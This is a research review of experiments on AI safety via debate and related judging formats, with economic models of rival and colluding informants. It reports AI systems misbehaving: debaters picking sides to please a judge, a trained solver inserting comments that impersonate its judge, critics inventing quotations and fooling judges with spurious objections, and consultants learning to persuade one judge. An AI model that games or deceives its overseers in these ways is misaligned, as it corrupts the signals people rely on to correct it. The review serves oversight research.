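Two debaters can also end up defending the same answer if both choose the side that suits the judge. In the 2025 experiment on moral questions, Carro and colleagues first recorded each model's own opinion. They then described a judge whose personality suggested the opposite view and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. The experiment kept the debaters on opposite sides by letting one choose and assigning the other side to its opponent.

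The 2026 experiment also measured how often copies of a model change their answers after discussion with one another, using judges rather than debaters. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to start from different beliefs, read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and copies in the majority 8% of the time. When the group had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the share of correct group decisions fell from 49% to 44%.

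Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the judges were drawn from several different models, but it did not improve panels of seven copies of one model. The judges on the mixed panels were also given different personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement. These judges had no side to defend, and debaters with firm instructions should be less likely to change their positions. Even so, the results suggest that two different models would make a safer pair of debaters than two copies of one.

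The remedy that Carro and colleagues chose has a drawback of its own, because it scripts part of the debate. A debater who must stick to one line of argument can't adjust it after a good objection, and the judge can't learn from which side concedes. They did not run debates without these rules, so nobody knows how far Claude Opus 4.5 would have drifted or how much useful information the judge lost because of the rules.

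### Rhetoric planned for one side

The remaining departure leaves the debaters apart but prescribes how one of them argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Every debate had six turns, with the same side always speaking first:

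1. In turns 1 and 2, each side described the case, choosing facts that favoured its accusation.
2. In turns 3 and 4, each side argued that its suspect was guilty.
3. In turns 5 and 6, each side answered the other's argument, without introducing new evidence.

Both debaters had the full story and had to keep to its facts. For each story, Liu and colleagues first produced a plain debate. They then rewrote one side's speeches in turns 3 to 6 to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

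- *anchoring*, the tendency to stick to whatever one hears first;
- *verbosity*, a preference for longer arguments;
- *fallacy oversight*, a failure to notice bad logic, such as a false choice between two options;
- *jargon*, trust in technical or legal language.

Each technique appeared on both sides of every story, in two versions, which made 64 manipulated debates. There were also 4 plain debates. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without the original story, and chose a culprit. They earned a small bonus for choosing correctly.

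To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues modelled the probability that a participant sides with the first speaker as

σ(α + β*X*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *X* is 1 if the first speaker used the rhetoric, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 in a plain debate. The number α captures how persuasive the first speaker was without any rhetoric, and β how far the rhetoric moved people. The average shift towards the side using it is then

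Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)].

Using the rhetoric raised a side's chance of winning by an estimated 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (*p* = .002). In an evenly matched debate, a side would win about 59% of the time if it used the rhetoric and 41% if its opponent did. The estimates for the separate techniques were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was significant on its own, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular technique works, or which works best.

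The shift favoured whichever side used the rhetoric, whether that side accused the culprit or the innocent suspect. Overall accuracy therefore need not fall if honest and dishonest debaters use these techniques equally. It falls if dishonest debaters use them more, which is likely if they have less evidence.

### Rebuttals that answered a different speech

The shift remained after both sides' rebuttals, but this doesn't show that rebuttals fail against rhetoric. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the plain version of the speeches, which the participants never saw.

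Suppose Alice's new speech claims that either the gardener or the cook must be guilty, although the story has five suspects. A live opponent would point out the other three, but Bob's rebuttal was written for an earlier version of her speech that didn't contain the mistake. The verbosity technique also gave the manipulated side an extra supporting reason, which the opponent's old rebuttal wasn't written to answer. In effect, the experiment set a debater with planned rhetoric against a scripted opponent, so it was closer to a test of what happens when one side can't respond than to a test of rhetoric in live debate.

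Keeping the opponent's speeches the same ensured that any difference in verdicts came from the rewritten side. But the most relevant comparison for AI debate would be to let the opponent write new rebuttals to the manipulated speeches and measure how much of the 8.6 points remained. A consultancy version, with the same rhetoric and no opponent, would show whether even a scripted rebuttal helps.

The researchers also had six language models judge each manipulated debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated the debate again. The 8.6-point effect is therefore closer to what a debater could achieve by testing its speeches on AI judges first than to the average effect of using jargon or long speeches. Training a debater to win would select for persuasive speeches in much the same way, so the selected effect may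 matter more for safety than the average.

The 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on whether both sides can adapt. When the researchers made both debaters more persuasive by generating more drafts of each speech and choosing the best, model judges became more accurate, so the added skill helped the honest side more. When they did the same for a lone consultant, with no opponent to reply, the judges became less accurate.

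Yet even with a live opponent, argument seems to have helped the dishonest side. In another test, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates considerably more accurately when the debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue in their own words. It was least accurate when they could argue but not quote. Verified evidence limited what a dishonest debater could claim, and free argument gave it more room to mislead.

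### Which costs researchers have measured

Of these departures, only prescribed rhetoric has measurably harmed judging, and only when the opponent can't adapt. Simultaneous rounds remove an observed order bias, and experiments have found no loss of accuracy from using them. Human judges did as well with finished transcripts as with interactive debates, to within about six points. Harm from drifting debaters is still only suspected, because researchers have seen models concede but have not measured how this affects verdicts.

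The results for simultaneous rounds are less reassuring than they look, because the model judges of 2024 did as well after one round, with no replies, as after three. Judges who get little from the debaters' replies won't lose much when a few replies arrive late or not at all. The same rules could do more harm when debaters answer each other well.

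## Two advocates who never hear each other, compared with trained debaters

Even if the model judges of 2024 gained little from replies, they might still benefit if the debaters had faced opponents thousands of times in training before writing speeches that respond to nobody. Arnesen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training one model to win debates and another to persuade a judge unopposed, then having the same judge read both models' arguments.

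### Training a debater against itself

As in the earlier debates about hidden stories, the questions came from *QuALITY*, only the debaters could read the story, and software checked their quotations. Arnesen and colleagues used only hard questions and set aside 433 of them for the final comparison. The debaters spoke simultaneously in each of two rounds, so each debater could reply to the other only in the second.

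The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. It first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4, and then practised against itself:

1. Two copies debate a question, and the system picks one of them as the target.
2. The target writes two versions of its opening speech, and its opponent writes one opening speech.
3. The debate continues separately from each version. The target again writes two versions of its next speech, which makes four complete transcripts.
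4. The judge reads each transcript and gives its confidence that the target's answer is correct.
5. An opening speech scores the average of the two transcripts that contain it. A second speech scores whatever its one transcript scored.
6. Training makes the higher-scoring speech in each pair more likely.

The last step uses a modified form of direct preference optimisation, a method that normally records only which of two texts is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If two speeches score *r*₀ and *r*₁, training aims for a model that prefers the first with probability

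σ(γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁)),

with σ as in the study of rhetoric and γ = 7 for debate.

Scores of 80% and 60% give a target of about 80%, whereas the standard method's target would be 100%. The judge's confidence in the two answers always adds up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum. The training never used the correct answers.

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, after training it to predict human verdicts. Before this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Had the judge kept agreeing that often, consultancy would have been too weak a baseline.

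### Adding one ingredient at a time

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. All three used a single consultant model, trained by the same method as the debaters to maximise the judge's confidence when it argued alone. In *single consultancy*, the judge reads two speeches for one answer. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the system averages the two results. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together.

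The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training. The harder questions are the 34% on which the debater chose to defend the wrong answer before it had practised against itself.

| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
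| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points. Getting a case for each answer added four points, and reading the two cases together added another three, so the debaters' ability to hear each other added at most two. Those two points come almost entirely from the harder questions, where debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. An opponent may therefore help most where the model's own first guess is wrong, although Arnesen and colleagues did not test whether the two gaps differ by more than chance.

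Training also had different effects on debaters and consultants. The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The consultant became more persuasive too. The judge sided with it 36% of the time at first and about 50% at the end, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

If accuracy stayed at 68%, we estimate that training raised how often the judge believed honest consultants from about 54% to 68%, and dishonest ones from about 18% to 32%. Both became more convincing by the same amount, so the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

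### One speech each

The two-point gap between debate and double consultancy has two possible causes. Unlike the consultants, the debaters could read each other's opening speeches and had trained against an opponent. To separate these causes, we need to compare the debaters and consultants in a format where no advocate can read the other's speeches.

Arnesen and colleagues ran such an experiment by training new models to give only one speech. A one-speech debate and a one-speech double consultancy look the same to the judge. Only the speakers' training differs. In training, a judge who had also read an opposing speech rewarded the debater, while a judge who had read only the consultant's speech rewarded the consultant.

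At the start of this training, the judge was equally accurate with the debater and the consultant. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any saved version of the consultant. These differences were statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultant.

The judge was also as accurate with these one-speech debates as with the two-round debates. Taken together, the results suggest that debate's advantage over double consultancy came mostly from practising against an opponent and hardly at all from answering one. (Taking rebuttals away from models that never had this training is a different experiment, since nothing has then prepared their speeches for opposition.)

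### How an unheard opponent can change a speech

A debater that never sees the opposing speech can still learn from it through its reward. Suppose Alice drafts two speeches, one that confidently asserts her answer and one that supports it with a quotation. The numbers below are invented.

| | Judge's confidence after the bare assertion | Judge's confidence after the quotation | Target preference for the quotation |
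|---|---|---|---|
| Alice argues alone | 60% | 62% | 55% |
| The judge also reads Bob's speech, which has a quotation | 35% | 55% | 80% |

When Alice argues alone, the judge has little reason to mark down a bare assertion, so training barely favours the quotation. (The target here uses γ = 10, the value for consultancy.) Next to Bob's evidence, the assertion looks unsupported, so training strongly favours the quotation. After many such comparisons, Alice quotes the story even when she doesn't know what Bob will say.

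The theory of scripted rivals supports the same conclusion. In the class S2P, a debater with the truth on its side needs one speech that beats every speech the opponent might give. Training against an improving opponent favours such speeches, while consultancy training only favours speeches that win when no one replies. The argument assumes that training makes each copy try to win, which could fail if the copies share some other aim.

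The two-round models behaved much as this explanation predicts. By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, even though its judge was told to trust only verified quotations, but its figure varied so much that the drop was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first speeches.

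Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge, assess the same models. Its verdicts on which debaters were more persuasive correlated almost perfectly with the trained judge's (0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant seems to have learned partly how to persuade the trained judge in particular.

### Refutation in the transcripts

More quotation does not always mean better evidence. Arnesen and colleagues published full debates on two randomly chosen questions. One asks whether a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. In his rehearsed proposals, he asks her to be "provisionally mine" and mentions needing a wife for a year or two.

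Before any debate training, Llama addressed its audience as "ladies and gentlemen" and quoted nothing. The fully trained debater arguing for a temporary arrangement opened by quoting the man himself. But its opponent padded its argument with a long quotation about him kicking a broken lift door, and presented this as proof of his commitment to marriage.

The refutations were worse. In its opening speech, before it had seen anything from its opponent, the fully trained debater said the opponent's quotation was "not found in the text". It repeated the charge in the second round and gave what it called the actual wording, which was identical to its opponent's. The software had marked the opponent's quotation as genuine.

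An earlier version of the model did something more useful by answering an argument in advance. Arguing for marriage, it used its opening speech to explain away the word "provisional", which its opponent was quoting at the same time. It had the story and the opposing answer, so it could anticipate the quotation. A scripted debater can prepare for predictable arguments like this, and a judge who sees only the transcript could easily mistake the result for a reply.

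Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation affected the verdicts. They suggested that either the debaters were not meaningfully refuting each other or their refutations did not help the judge. The lift story supports the first explanation. The judge's training may have contributed to the second, because some of its training examples contained only the opening speech of a consultancy, labelled with the verdict a person gave after the third speech. The finding is limited to a small model and this judge in 2024, and doesn't show that refutation is useless in general.

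### Other explanations for the gap

The one-speech result could be partly luck. Two training runs with the same settings can turn out differently, and saved versions from a single run are not independent, so beating every consultant version from the halfway point is weaker evidence than it sounds. Repeating each kind of training run several times would show how much weaker.

Another reason for caution comes from the same group's preliminary experiments, which also used one speech per side but with Llama 2 and Mixtral, two older open models. The judge was about as accurate with double consultancy as with debate (*p* = 0.38). More skilled speakers led to more accurate verdicts, but the trend was nearly the same in both formats, so the features unique to debate could not explain it.

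That null result is less damaging than it looks, because the experiment mainly tested whether better speakers help a judge. It provided little evidence about whether practice against an opponent does. The group compared four models, only one of which had gone through preference training. Most of the differences in skill came from using a larger model, giving it more transcripts to imitate, or choosing the best of several drafts.

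The group expected the benefits of debate training to appear in longer debates, where the debaters could interact. In the later study, training already helped in single speeches, and a second round brought no measurable improvement.

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an older experiment in which Claude 2 debaters, trained with reinforcement learning, gave one speech each and never saw the opponent's. They became more persuasive, but here too judges were not clearly more accurate with the stronger debaters. Training the judge on correct answers did help, raising its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from reading debates better and not from memorising answers. The experiment didn't train any models to argue alone, so it can't show whether opposition improved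 the speeches.

Even if the 2024 gap is real, something other than the opponent's skill may have caused it. A judge that reads both sides is more accurate, so it also gives better feedback during training. A consultant might have improved just as much if the judge had read its speeches next to a fixed, mediocre case for the other answer. Arnesen and colleagues did not test this, which would require a third group of models trained beside a fixed opposing speech.

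### Debate training in 2026

A larger experiment has since supported the broader finding that training with an opponent helps a judge more than training without one, but only with limits on the critic. The narrower finding, about speeches that don't respond to an opponent, does not appear to have been repeated.

In the larger experiment, from Google DeepMind in 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic. The critic read the solution before criticizing it, neither role had to defend an assigned answer, and the comparison was with a solver trained alone, so this was not a replication. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout.

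The solver trained alone reached a peak of 72.6% correct on held-out problems and then got worse, even as its reward kept rising. A solver trained with a critic reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. One trained directly on an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but the stability matters more because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment.

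The solver trained alone also learned tricks aimed at its judge, much as the 2024 consultant seems to have done. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The solver that faced a critic did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Replies mattered more here than in 2024, but only for a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, it stayed reliable for longer if the solver could answer the critic, and the solver was more accurate too. With the normal judge, the reply gave no advantage in early tests. A judge that can check a solution itself needs the solver's reply less.

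The exchanges were often poor. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and solvers answered in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent project on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to the easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve. Even so, they think players in debate training will by default learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, as the word limit restrained their own critic.

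One of their smaller tests closely resembles the one-speech experiment but had the opposite result. The judge read two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. As in a one-speech debate, the two solutions were written independently and competed directly. Yet the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time.

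The most likely reason is that the two solutions did not have to disagree. If each has an independent 70% chance of being right, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. In those 58% of comparisons, the judge has to choose based on something other than correctness, such as style. In every one of the 2024 debates, exactly one side was right. Kenton and colleagues' test was preliminary and used a different task, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. But it suggests that when two advocates never hear each other, having a rival improves their speeches only if they have to defend opposite answers.

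## Debate with the rebuttals removed

In double consultancy, neither side replies to the other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal kept only one reply, a critique of the answer in dispute, and removed everything the debaters said afterwards. The judges did about as well without the later speeches.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

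One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons. The two then make speeches over two rounds, speaking simultaneously in each, without changing their positions. Finally, a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct.

Removing either the critic or the later speeches gives four versions, which differ in what the judge reads:

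| | No critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| **No later speeches** | Openings-only consultancy: the solution | Openings-only debate: the solution and the critic's opening |
| **Two rounds of speeches** | Consultancy: the solution and the proposer's defence of it | Debate: the solution, the critic's opening and speeches from both sides |

The consultant here defends an answer it chose itself. That makes consultancy a stronger baseline than in experiments where the consultant has to argue for a false answer half the time.

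The critic doesn't have an assigned side either. In the programming debates, the instructions described a collaborative review that both debaters could win, and the critic lost if it endorsed a faulty solution or rejected a sound one. The debaters responded to each other but weren't opponents. A reader of the authors' plain-language account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that the format sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the authors agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

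These experiments used 976 programming problems, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and must produce the next grid exactly. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so a critic, unlike the debaters in the experiments with long stories, could not help by quoting text the judge couldn't see.

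### Counting both kinds of mistake

A judge that accepts every solution is right as often as the proposer is, which here was 60% to 74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues wanted a score that gives little credit for this, so they used macro-F1. It starts by scoring the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions:

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *e*),

where *h* is how many solutions of that type the judge labelled correctly, and *e* is the judge's total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

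The table applies this to one of their pairings, scaling the published error rates to 1,000 solutions, 737 correct and 263 incorrect. The first column shows an imaginary judge that accepts every solution.

| | Accepts everything | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 737 | 702 | 703 |
| Incorrect solutions rejected | 0 | 103 | 176 |
| Mistakes | 263 | 195 | 121 |
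| Accuracy | 73.7% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| F1 on correct solutions | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.921 |
| F1 on incorrect solutions | 0 | 0.514 | 0.744 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.424 | 0.696 | 0.832 |

Debate improves macro-F1 by about 14 points here but accuracy by only 7. Nearly all of the improvement is on incorrect solutions, which are rarer than correct ones and so count for more in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

### Where the critic helped

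The experiment used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The Qwen models come from Alibaba and the gpt-oss models from OpenAI.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solves alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) |
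| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped the first three judges and had no detectable effect on the other two. It helped mainly by getting those three judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. If a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, accepting a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because it trains the model to produce more solutions like it.

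About half of the gain in the first row came from a poor baseline. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test of the program, which led it to reject correct programs, sometimes because of bugs it had invented. When Elasky and colleagues removed these warnings, consultancy improved by 8 points and debate by only 1. This reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate.

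A stronger judge narrowed the gap further. With Qwen3.5-122B as both debater and judge, debate beat consultancy by 3.3 points under the original instructions and by 1.9 under the simpler ones, which could be chance (*p* = 0.12). Debate itself hardly changed, but the stronger judge needed less help to assess a solution.

### What the later speeches added

For the three judges that benefited from debate, removing the later speeches left between 94% and 99% of verdicts the same:

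| Judge | Same verdict with and without later speeches | Change in error rate from adding them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 96.3% | +0.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.1% | −0.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.6% | −1.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | −0.2 points |

Few verdicts changed, and the changes mostly cancelled out. For Opus 4.5, the speeches changed 7 of 119 verdicts, four from acceptance to rejection and three the other way. With so few puzzles, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but not a large one.

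The speeches did change 132 of the verdicts given by Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, 104 of them from rejecting a solution to accepting it. Its accuracy did not noticeably improve.

The later speeches also more than doubled the cost. With the larger Qwen debater, a full debate cost about 6 cents per problem and an openings-only debate about 2 cents. With the Claude pairing, they cost $1.55 and $0.76.

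Some of the published transcripts suggest why the judges gained so little. In one, the critic simulated a correct program by hand, forgot a step that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty simulation. In a puzzle debate, a critic misread a 6 as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic stood by its reading. In a third debate, the critic raised a sound objection and then abandoned it. The judge rejected the faulty solution only because it checked the objection for itself.

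We can't tell from these examples how common such exchanges were. But they do show that a second or third speech adds little if the speaker can't recognise a good reply. Training might improve that ability.

### Better critics, and judges that check them

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings with two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at assessing solutions, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on the critic's word.

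A test of the first condition compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge that had seen only the solution. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic scored clearly higher. The smaller Qwen critic scored only 0.7 points higher than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic scored lower than its judge.

This explains more than the common observation that models are better at checking answers than at finding them. Models were better at checking in all five pairings, including the two where debate had no effect. A critic doesn't help a judge that can check answers as well as the critic can.

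For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' responses and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing a program on a new input. These are the rates among correct verdicts:

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Openings-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
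| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The first three judges kept checking after a critic joined, but the other two checked much less. In one programming debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out in its last speech that a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

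No person checked Claude's ratings, but a fall from 82% to 16% is too large to blame on small errors in them.

The evidence for needing both conditions is weaker. Both held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment didn't test either one alone. The first might be enough. If a critic is better than the judge and usually honest, a judge that copied its verdicts without checking them would also improve. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if the judge were copying. Checking is essential when the critic is dishonest or working with the proposer, but this experiment included neither case.

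### The reply that remained

The critic read the solution before writing its opening, so even the "openings-only" debate includes one side's response to the other. In this respect, the critic is like a responsive Bob in the counting game.

In one debate, the program was supposed to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. For three nodes, the minimum is 5, but the program accepted 3 and 4. When the judge saw only the solution, it worked through the problem's examples and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed to the faulty limit. The judge then worked out the correct one, tested a total of 3 and rejected the program.

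A scripted critic could have stated the correct limit in advance, but only by guessing that the program would get this condition wrong, out of everything in the problem. The experiment shows that one response to the solution was as useful to these judges as several, but it doesn't show that scripted critics work.

The debaters in the one-speech debates of 2024 had practised against opponents but couldn't read the opposing speech, unlike the critics here, who could read the solution but had no debate training.

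### A critique of the wrong solution

To measure how much the critic gains from reading the solution, researchers would need to vary what it reads and keep the rest the same. The judge could assess each solution alongside one of three critiques of equal length:

- a critique of that solution;
- a critique of a different solution to the same problem;
- a critique written from the problem alone, listing likely mistakes and ways to test for them.

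If only the first helped, the benefit would come from the critic responding to the solution. If all three helped equally, the critique might be working as a general reminder to check, or as a second opinion on the problem. A mixed result seems likely for programming, because any experienced critic can suggest testing an input of zero without seeing the program, but few could predict an unusual mistake.

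For the puzzles, we can't tell from the published figures how much the critic gained from reading the proposer's grid. Suppose a critic ignored the proposer's grid, solved the puzzle itself and rejected any grid that differed from its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% of these puzzles alone. Assuming two copies never make the same mistake, we estimate that such a critic would be right about 77% of the time if the copies succeeded independently, and always right if they succeeded on the same puzzles. The real critic was right 91% of the time, which is between those two figures.

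The closest test to this control was a small one of double consultancy. Elasky and colleagues had two copies of the debater solve each programming problem separately and defend their own solutions, and the judge assessed both. Compared with a single consultant, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points with the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one. Extra argument from a model that hadn't read the other's solution was therefore no substitute for a critique. But this didn't test a scripted critic, because the second consultant was defending its own solution, not trying to find faults in the other's.

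This kind of control can change how we interpret an experiment. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied a different sort of debate, in which several models vote on whether code is correct, see one another's verdicts and vote again. The models usually ended up unanimous. Most of that unanimity would have formed even if each model had reconsidered without seeing the others' verdicts, and much of it would have formed if they had seen random labels, so unanimity alone doesn't show that the models persuaded each other.

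### More rounds when the question is harm

Later rounds helped more in an experiment on judging safety. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,100 responses that AI models gave to people trying to get harmful content. A critic argued that a response was unsafe, a defender challenged the critic's claims, and a judge scored the risk. In the main version, the same small model, Qwen3-14B, played all three roles.

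They measured how well the judge agreed with human labels using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If a judge agrees with people on 88% of responses and chance alone would produce 60% agreement, then κ = 0.28/0.40 = 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Maximum rounds of debate | Agreement with people (κ) | Cost compared with three rounds |
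|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.696 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.714 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.733 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.726 | 106% |
| 5 | 0.722 | 113% |

The first round produced about three-quarters of the total gain, which fits the finding that most of a debate's value comes early. But the second and third rounds added 0.038, whereas later speeches added nothing measurable in the programming and puzzle debates. Even the one-round version included a rebuttal, because the defender's job was to challenge the critic's claims.

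Lin and colleagues think longer debates did slightly worse because noise and errors built up, but the decline is small and they give no confidence intervals. Debates could also stop early if the two sides agreed on the level of risk or began repeating themselves. The fourth and fifth rounds added so little cost that many debates had probably finished by then.

Later rounds may have helped here because of the type of question. Whether a response is harmful depends on context and intent, so each side's replies to the other may help the judge more than they would in deciding whether a program works, which a single counterexample can settle. Another possible reason is that the judge was a small model. In Google DeepMind's training experiment, a rebuttal helped only when the researchers had weakened the judge.

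Extra computation may also explain the improvement from 0.571 to 0.733. Three rounds of debate use more than three times as much computation as none, and Lin and colleagues did not test a judge that used the same amount to reread only the response. They also did not test debaters who wrote just as much without seeing each other's arguments. The improvement therefore measures the effect of the whole debate process and does not isolate the value of replying.

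### Checkable tasks and untrained debaters

Elasky and colleagues base their two conditions on five pairings, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. A broader difference in ability could explain both the better critics and the more careful judges. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis and recommend that developers measure both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate.

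They chose programming and puzzles because a computer can check the answers, but when the answer key is wrong, a judge that follows a good argument gets marked down for it. In the group's earlier work with another programming benchmark, judges accepted 90% of the faulty solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The group blamed ambiguous problems and faulty tests, and a later review of that benchmark flagged 57% of its 1,140 tasks.

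In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report that models solving mathematics problems often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could refute a step without showing that the answer was wrong. This makes it hard to predict how well a single critique would work for a research plan, where the reasoning matters as much as the conclusion and there may be no answer key.

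None of these debaters had received debate training, and such training could make later speeches more valuable. Like the two-turn study of 2022, the experiment couldn't show whether expecting a reply deters debaters from making false claims, because removing the later speeches didn't change what they had already written.

The critics in the openings-only debates were willing to agree in their openings, but training could also change that if it rewarded them for disagreeing. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker", who confirms correct solutions and objects only to real flaws, but rewarded them whenever the judge rejected the solution. These critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when they behaved just like critics told to attack.

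Some evidence comes from a substitute for training that uses less compute. A model writes several drafts, and the system keeps the one most likely to win. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used this method on debates with a proposal, a critique and a rebuttal. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic made the proposer more accurate, but choosing the critic's best drafts added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary tests, however, a solver trained against a fixed critic, which could not learn alongside it, did no better than one trained alone.

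## Rival and colluding informants in economic models

Economists studied judges who depend on biased informants decades before anyone proposed AI debate. Several of their models directly compare rival informants with colluding ones, which none of the debate experiments did. In some of these models, the judge learns everything even though the informants never reply to each other.

### Choosing evidence before anyone knows the answer

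In 2017 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica published a theory of competition in persuasion. In their model, each informant chooses a *signal*, a test whose result depends on the truth and possibly on chance. For example, a blood test that comes back positive for 95% of sick people and 10% of healthy people is a signal. The informants choose their signals simultaneously, before any of them knows the truth. The judge then sees every chosen test and its result.

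One set of tests is more informative than another if the judge could reproduce the second set's results by adding random noise to the first set's. The *collusive outcome* is the information the informants would provide if they chose their tests together to maximize their combined payoff. In a competitive equilibrium, each informant chooses alone, and none can gain by switching tests.

Colluding informants can reveal more than competing ones. Suppose two witnesses each know half of the combination to a safe, and both would benefit if the judge opened it. If each expects the other to stay silent, speaking up achieves nothing, so silence is an equilibrium. If the witnesses colluded, they would give the judge both halves.

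Gentzkow and Kamenica found the condition that rules such cases out. Whatever tests the others have chosen, each informant must be able, alone, to bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative than what those tests already provide. Neither witness can do this with half a combination. When the condition holds, competition is never less informative than collusion, whatever the informants want. (This is slightly weaker than "always at least as informative", because two sets of tests can reveal different things.)

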